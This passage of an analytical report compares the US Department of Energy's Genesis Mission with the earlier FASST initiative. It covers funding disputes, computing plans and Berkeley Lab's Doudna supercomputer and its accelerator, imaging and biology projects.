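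Genesis also has much more outside support than FASST ever had. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies had committed $2.5 billion. Much of the companies' share is computing time and access to models, so its dollar value depends on the prices the companies assign.

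### Where the money came from

The executive order provided no money, and Congress has been reluctant to add much. For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new DOE office for AI and quantum technology, which would support Genesis and build AI supercomputers. The same budget proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, to $7.1 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The cuts would fall mostly on research, according to AIP's coverage; the materials and chemistry program, for instance, would lose 20 percent of its budget. A laboratory that received an AI project could therefore lose the experiments meant to supply its data.

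Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request. House appropriators proposed $8.525 billion for the Office of Science and, in their committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary*, promised more support for AI and Genesis. They also asked DOE for more detail on the program's costs and infrastructure needs (AGU, 2026). *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the Senate committee published its draft on November 12, 2026. The draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three DOE offices, close to the $455 million requested for FASST two years earlier. In late November, Congress had still not passed a final bill, and DOE was operating under a stopgap law that was due to expire on December 11.

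The first year's awards therefore came mainly from money DOE already had. The Institute for Progress found that most of it came from regular appropriations, including money for work the Office of Science was already funding, and from the laboratories' own discretionary research funds. As Lockwood understood it, DOE took the $293 million for its call for proposals from its program offices' research budgets, relabeled it as Genesis, and then made the same offices compete to win it back.

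By November 2026, the press had reported that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil rejected the charge in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, an interview with Zhang (2026). At an earlier hearing, according to AIP, he had denied any tension between DOE's new technology offices and its basic science, calling their work "complementary". But a longtime observer of the department, speaking anonymously to journalist Adrian Cho after DOE announced its reorganization, warned that "we can't abandon the rest of science".

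The dispute is partly about what counts as diversion. If a chemistry program loses $10 million and its chemists win $10 million back for AI projects, total funding for chemistry is unchanged, but chemists whose work has no use for AI have lost a source of funding. The $293 million was under 4 percent of the Office of Science's budget of roughly $8 billion, but a larger share of what it spends on research grants, because much of the budget pays to run facilities. Lockwood and the Institute for Progress agree that little of the money was new, and the record of appropriations supports them. It is much less clear how much other research went unfunded as a result. To settle that, DOE would have to publish what each program gave up and what its researchers got back.

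### How far Genesis continued FASST

Lockwood writes that FASST "has been replaced by Genesis". The Institute for Progress treats FASST as an earlier Biden administration effort that "never got beyond the planning stage". Neither cites a DOE decision that turned one program into the other. The awards provide firmer evidence of continuity. Zhang found that DOE had first opened some of the initial $320 million in Genesis awards to applicants in 2024, before Genesis existed. Genesis therefore took over some AI work already under way at DOE, but this does not show that every award came from FASST, which had no budget of its own.

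The two programs are most alike in how they treat data. Gil told Congress in December 2025 that DOE would have to go through science "field by field" to prepare useful datasets, and called data "the heart of the equation". The laboratories had been making the same argument since 2020. Progress has been slow, and a year later Gil told Wilkinson that making existing data AI-ready still required "a huge amount of effort".

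Gil has argued for AI supercomputers that complement DOE's high-precision simulation machines, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). Stevens had wanted the same division. Lockwood lists three machines under the Genesis name: Lux at Oak Ridge, and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne. He calls Lux and Equinox, with about 10,000 GPUs each, modest, though they are not so small by the standards of the FASST plan. Nvidia's B200, the type of chip in Equinox, peaks at about 2.25 million billion low-precision calculations a second, so 10,000 of them could reach about 22 AI exaflops. Stevens's target for fiscal 2026 was 20. His later targets would take far more machines than these.

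Genesis departs further from FASST in its plans for scientists to use commercial models alongside DOE's own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are among the companies that have signed agreements with the department. In this respect Genesis is closer to FASST 2.0 than to the 2024 roadmap. DOE still plans to build its own models, and Gil has said the mission should be judged partly on whether it produces frontier models tailored to science. The Institute for Progress thinks ready-made language models will not be enough for many of the challenges, but it wants DOE to explain what each new model would add to what companies already offer.

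The 26 challenges correspond to FASST's applications pillar, and most grew out of existing projects at the laboratories. S. 4664 had also called for 500 new researchers to build the workforce. Genesis has a graduate fellowship. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) describes it as training in two fields at once, with time at the national laboratories and in industry.

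The safety and governance aims fared worst. None of the 26 challenges is about evaluating the risks of AI itself. Six concern national security, but most of these use AI to detect nuclear threats, trace nuclear materials or speed up weapons work. The measures of success that Gil gave Congress in December 2025 were computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the problem-solving ability of the models, and how many scientists adopt them. None of these measures covers deception or autonomous action, two of the risks listed in S. 4664. The change in priorities may have begun before Genesis, since one of Hoisie's slides had already favored investment in AI capabilities over "mitigating AI risks".

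DOE may still be testing models for dangerous abilities elsewhere, especially at the NNSA, which was doing so in 2024. But the other half of the governance argument was that DOE would give the government expertise independent of the AI companies, and that is harder to argue for Genesis, which relies on those companies for models and computing time. Genesis also lacks the legal basis that S. 4664 would have given FASST. Gil told Axios in June 2026 that Congress would have to codify the mission in a bipartisan law for it to last.

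## Berkeley Lab in the programs that followed, 2025 and 2026

FASST never got its own supercomputers, but Berkeley Lab was already buying Doudna, the next main system at NERSC. Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited the lab on May 29, 2025, to announce it. Six months later DOE launched the Genesis Mission, and the lab had a leading role in three of its first projects.

### Doudna

Dell is building the Doudna supercomputer with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. It is named after Jennifer Doudna, the Berkeley Lab biochemist who won a Nobel Prize for her work on gene editing. According to Berkeley Lab's *DOE Announces New Supercomputer Powered by Dell and NVIDIA* (2025), the machine will have more than ten times the performance of Perlmutter, for simulation, data analysis and AI.

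NERSC's *The Next Generation* describes Doudna as the first supercomputer meant for urgent, interactive work with DOE's experiments. ESnet will stream measurements to Doudna from instruments around the country so scientists can analyze an experiment while it is still running. Sudip Dosanjh, NERSC's director, gave the example of a telescope whose operators need to know quickly when to refocus it. "It's not just about AI," he said in SiliconANGLE's *AI and supercomputing converge as NERSC prepares its Doudna system* (2025), an interview that Dell sponsored.

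The plans for Doudna, which Wright presented as part of a "global race for AI dominance", are older than FASST. NERSC circulated a draft request for bids in 2023. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Lawrence Berkeley releases draft RFP for NERSC-10 exascale supercomputer*, the draft named AI as one of three main uses and asked for a special section of the machine to speed up AI work. The final version, NERSC's *Request for Proposal (RFP) No.: N10-30824* (2024), appeared on March 13, 2024, with bids due on April 26, 11 days before DOE announced FASST. This suggests that NERSC was planning for AI without FASST, so Doudna is not evidence that the initiative brought the lab a computer.

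In January 2026 Dell delivered Cech, a small early system on which NERSC can rehearse the installation and test software. It has 144 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Doudna's. Berkeley Lab (2026) gives its top speed as 1.44 billion billion calculations a second in 4-bit arithmetic, which is very coarse. At 16-bit precision, a common choice for training, Cech would reach about a third of an AI exaflop. Stevens had wanted FASST to have 20 AI exaflops by fiscal 2026. The lab plans to use Cech for Genesis after the tests.

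NERSC expected the full Doudna machine in late 2026, and the Department of Energy described the project in its fiscal 2027 budget request as entering the "delivery phase". As of early December, there appears to have been no public announcement that the machine had arrived.

Even when it does, Doudna will be a poor fit for the largest models in the FASST plan. If the tenfold gain applies to AI training, training Stevens's trillion-parameter example would use all of NERSC's GPU time for about seven months instead of nearly six years. NERSC could hardly set aside that much, because its users already ask for three to ten times as much computing as it can supply. Doudna is better suited to smaller scientific models and to analyzing live experiments, which is also what the lab's first Genesis projects need.

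### MOAT: an assistant for particle accelerators

The three projects are part of the lab's work with the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), the Argonne-led group that DOE funded to build self-improving scientific models. In the Multi-Office particle Accelerator Team (MOAT), Berkeley Lab works with six other DOE laboratories and with companies including Nvidia and AMD. Jean-Luc Vay, who heads accelerator modeling at Berkeley Lab, leads the project. The project uses measurements, simulations and operating records from DOE's accelerators and light sources, which make up half of the department's user facilities.

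MOAT began with the Accelerator Assistant, a tool the lab had already built for its Advanced Light Source. The light source steers electrons around a ring to produce X-rays, and its control system has hundreds of thousands of variables. An engineer describes a goal in ordinary language. A language model then draws up a plan, finds the relevant variables, writes code to analyze the data, and operates the machine through its normal control software, using a limited set of tools.

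*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025), whose lead author is Thorsten Hellert of Berkeley Lab, describes the first use of an agentic AI system to carry out a multistage physics experiment on a working synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator like the one at the Advanced Light Source. Preparation took about a hundredth of the usual time. The paper came out two months before Genesis began, so the program can be credited only with spreading the tool.

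Some later accounts apply the hundredfold figure slightly more broadly. Berkeley Lab's *AI for Smarter, More Powerful, More Efficient Particle Accelerators* (2026) still applies it to setting up the experiment. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, applies it to "specific tasks", and the Department of Energy applies it to operators' queries in general, once the system is fully deployed. Running the experiment and understanding the results still take time, so none of these claims means that an accelerator will produce a hundred times as much science.

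Getting the assistant to work elsewhere was harder, because every accelerator is custom-built. Hellert's team turned it into a platform, Osprey, which accesses a facility's controls, archived measurements and written records through separate standard connections. Engineers can then replace the language model without rebuilding the connections, as *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) explains. Argonne's Advanced Photon Source uses Osprey for tasks such as tracing the cause of a 60-hertz wobble in the beam. According to DOE, eight facilities have installed the platform and seven laboratories are developing it together.

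MOAT also plans to build a "digital twin" of each accelerator complex, a simulation that learns from data sent by the real machine. Operators could try a change on the twin before making it on the real machine. The project also plans to train the AI on decades of records of how operators fixed faults, so that it can suggest a repair and cite the source. Fermilab, which will test the tools on its own research accelerator, still described MOAT's systems as early-stage.

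An assistant that can change the settings of a large machine can also make expensive mistakes. Berkeley Lab claims that the system's interactions with the accelerator are traceable and that its design prevents accidental or unintended operations. That is a strong claim for software with a short record on a few machines. The 2025 paper also calls the automated procedures safe and auditable, and says the assistant followed the same safety constraints as operators. Evidence from longer use will matter more as people become less involved. Osprey can already write control logic and change settings directly, and DOE wants it to support "fully autonomous operations", including recovery from faults.

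### SYNAPS-I: reading X-ray and neutron images

SYNAPS-I (Synergistic Neutron and Photon Science – Intelligence) works with the output of the experiments. Alex Hexemer of the Advanced Light Source leads the project, with partners at Argonne, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and SLAC. It covers seven user facilities and has 60 researchers, according to the Advanced Light Source.

DOE's light and neutron sources produce tens of petabytes of data a year. According to Meta (2026), detectors that once captured an image every six seconds can now capture 100,000 a second, and nobody can examine all those images by hand. Berkeley Lab's *How a Machine Learning Pipeline Could Accelerate Innovation* (2026) describes two tasks that the project aims to automate.

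In the first, ptychography, an X-ray beam scans overlapping spots on a sample, a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each spot, and a computer reconstructs a sharp image from the patterns. The SYNAPS-I team built a model with about a billion parameters that incorporates the physics of this process, and tested it at Argonne. Fast reconstruction would let scientists catch a misaligned sample during their session. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, they often discovered such errors only afterward.

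The second task is segmentation, or marking the boundaries of the structures in an image. A battery material can contain millions of grains and particles, and tracing them by hand is slow. Hexemer said existing AI models could segment pictures of everyday objects but did not work well on scientific data. The team therefore took two open models from Meta and trained them further on images from DOE facilities. SAM 3 draws boundaries, and DINOv3 identifies structures. Being able to download the models mattered because the laboratories keep unpublished data on government computers.

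The best result so far comes from a study of drought in grapevines. The team scanned vine stems at the Advanced Light Source and used the models to label the water-carrying vessels, showing which had dried out. An expert had needed a month to label the scan from each time point. The new system produced a labeled 3D image in about 15 minutes, using 300 GPUs at NERSC and other centers. That is at most 75 GPU-hours, a very small share of what NERSC delivers in a year.

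The account comes from Meta, which has an interest in making its models look good, and it includes no error rate. If the models often mistook dry vessels for full ones, their speed would be of little use. But they saved enough time for an expert to check a sample of the labels. The approach also looks much like the one Lockwood recommended for FASST. DOE concentrated on scientific data and fairly small models, and left the expensive general training to a company.

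### OPAL: biology in automated laboratories

The third project, the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL), aims to shorten the path from discovering a gene to using it in a product. Berkeley Lab works on it with Oak Ridge, Argonne and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state, and plans to collaborate with two outside organizations, Teselagen and FutureHouse. Paul Adams, who heads biosciences at Berkeley Lab, is the project's lead contact.

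Berkeley Lab's team is developing foundation models that link a microbe's genes to what they do, and connecting them to laboratory robots. A model might suggest which genes to alter so that a microbe makes more of an ingredient for jet fuel. Robots would then run the experiments, and the results would improve the next suggestion. Eventually, AI agents are supposed to manage whole investigations. Berkeley Lab expects scientists to quickly complete work that would otherwise take weeks, months or years, but no results from OPAL appear to be public yet.

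Adams said the field needed to collect "significantly more data" to realize the potential of AI. The light sources, by contrast, have more data than researchers can interpret. The Joint Genome Institute gives the lab an enormous collection of DNA sequences, but a sequence alone does not show what a gene does in a living cell. The models need experimental data to learn that, so OPAL depends on its robots as much as on the lab's existing databases.

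### The shared platform

Berkeley Lab also leads BASE, a part of ModCon that is setting up "core AI capabilities" for many of the Genesis teams, according to the lab's page on the mission. The lab has published little else about BASE, so outsiders have no good way to tell whether this is its most influential job in Genesis or a fairly routine one.

Berkeley Lab has a much clearer role in the American Science Cloud, which links DOE's instruments, data and supercomputers. The lab's NERSC supplies computing and its ESnet carries the data, while Oak Ridge coordinates the platform. DOE launched both the cloud and ModCon under the 2025 tax and spending law.

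Dylan McReynolds, who runs the data platforms program at the Advanced Light Source, described to Lee the cloud's first uses there. SYNAPS-I had relied on an outside company to transfer its files and now uses the cloud's own service. It has also begun launching image reconstructions through the cloud's job scheduler. Next, the team wants to keep its trained models running on DOE's supercomputers so it does not have to reload them for every dataset. The participating facilities have 17 beamlines, or experimental stations, for 3D imaging, and McReynolds expects faster processing for hundreds of experiments a year.

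McReynolds acknowledged that the team could "do this all before". The gain is a common set of tools that the laboratories can share and maintain more easily, which is close to what the 2020 town hall report recommended.

The High Performance Data Facility has a definite place in this plan, whereas its use for FASST was only inferred. In its fiscal 2027 request, DOE calls the facility the foundation for the cloud's data services. It has not yet been built. It received $16 million in fiscal 2026 to complete its design, and DOE asked for $32 million for 2027 to take it to the next approvals. DOE also proposed raising ESnet's budget from $97.3 million to $103 million, partly to meet the needs of AI and the cloud, and cutting NERSC's from $154.3 million to $151 million.

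### The awards of 2026

In July 2026 Berkeley Lab announced that it would lead 13 of the new Genesis projects and join more than 30 others, about one in seven of the nearly 300 selected. These are Phase 1 awards, in which each team builds a way of working with AI and tests whether it speeds up discovery or improves predictions. A negative result would also be useful, since DOE could avoid paying for a larger version.

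One project, HERALD, will use AI to vet decades of secure government research on nuclear energy so that companies can use it. A low error rate matters more than speed in this vetting, because releasing one sensitive document could do more harm than withholding many harmless ones. Another project will build digital twins of the superconducting magnets that future fusion plants would need. A third, the Agentic HPC Pipeline Initiative, will help American manufacturers run DOE's research software on commercial cloud computers.

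Three of the 13 concern water or rainfall, three concern new materials, and two concern nuclear waste storage. None centers on genomes or X-ray imaging, which OPAL and SYNAPS-I already cover. The lab's role in Genesis thus extends beyond its famous facilities and draws heavily on earth and energy scientists who had a smaller part in the FASST discussions.

MOAT won one of the larger Phase II awards in October. The 12 awards average about $13 million. Berkeley Lab's *Super Intelligence for Particle Accelerators Gets Another Boost* describes a multiyear project with 16 institutions that will bring Osprey to more accelerators and connect it to digital twins. The team also wants to use AI to design new machines. A designer has to choose the type, strength, length and position of each magnet, and only a handful of the countless combinations work well. Hellert thinks "dozens of facilities worldwide"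 will eventually use Osprey. Its spread from one accelerator to eight facilities makes that plausible, though a facility can install the software without relying on it every day.

### The lab's account of its own role

In December 2025 Carol Burns, still the deputy director for research, explained why the lab was well placed for Genesis. She listed its strengths, from user facilities to partnerships, nearly word for word as she had for FASST 15 months earlier, although the program now had a new name, a new president and a largely different purpose. The lab's case was stronger in one respect, because it could now point to projects that DOE had funded.

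Branden Brough, who coordinates the lab's AI efforts, was more concerned with speed. He told Barcklay and Vu that some of the first Genesis projects had to deliver results within months and major results by summer. He said that waiting for the next call for proposals would be "too long" and that researchers should form teams and start experimenting at once, so that they could show results when the call came. This was sensible advice for winning awards, but it favored groups that already had money and staff to spare. DOE's first call followed only three months later.

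Katherine Yelick, who had co-chaired the 2019 town halls, became director on July 1, 2026, according to Berkeley Lab. When the July awards came out, she said AI was helping the lab's researchers speed up discovery, and called Genesis "an opportunity to pioneer better AI tools and approaches for all of science". With the second point, she went beyond Burns's list by presenting the lab as a developer of AI methods as well as a supplier of data and computers. Osprey is the best evidence so far for that role.

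When Mike Witherell announced his retirement in July 2025, Berkeley Lab credited him with leading initiatives in AI and quantum science that "foresaw national priorities and have since become major DOE initiatives". The dates support the claim of foresight in AI, but not all of the credit to Witherell. The lab funded its ML4Sci initiative in fiscal 2016, eight years before FASST, and its Math Foundry was older still. It also shared leadership of the 2019 town halls with Argonne and Oak Ridge. But fiscal 2016 began in October 2015, and Witherell did not become director until March 2016. When it announced Yelick's appointment, Berkeley Lab said she had led the launch of Machine Learning for Science, presumably ML4Sci.

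The second half of the claim is harder to support, because nothing in the public record shows DOE turning the lab's initiative into a national one. In July 2025 the bill to create FASST had expired and Genesis was four months away, although Congress had just given DOE $150 million for scientific AI models. By May 2026 the lab was claiming only that Machine Learning for Science had "informed" Genesis. That is plausible, since Yelick brought her experience to the town halls, but the lab has not identified any part of Genesis that came from the initiative.
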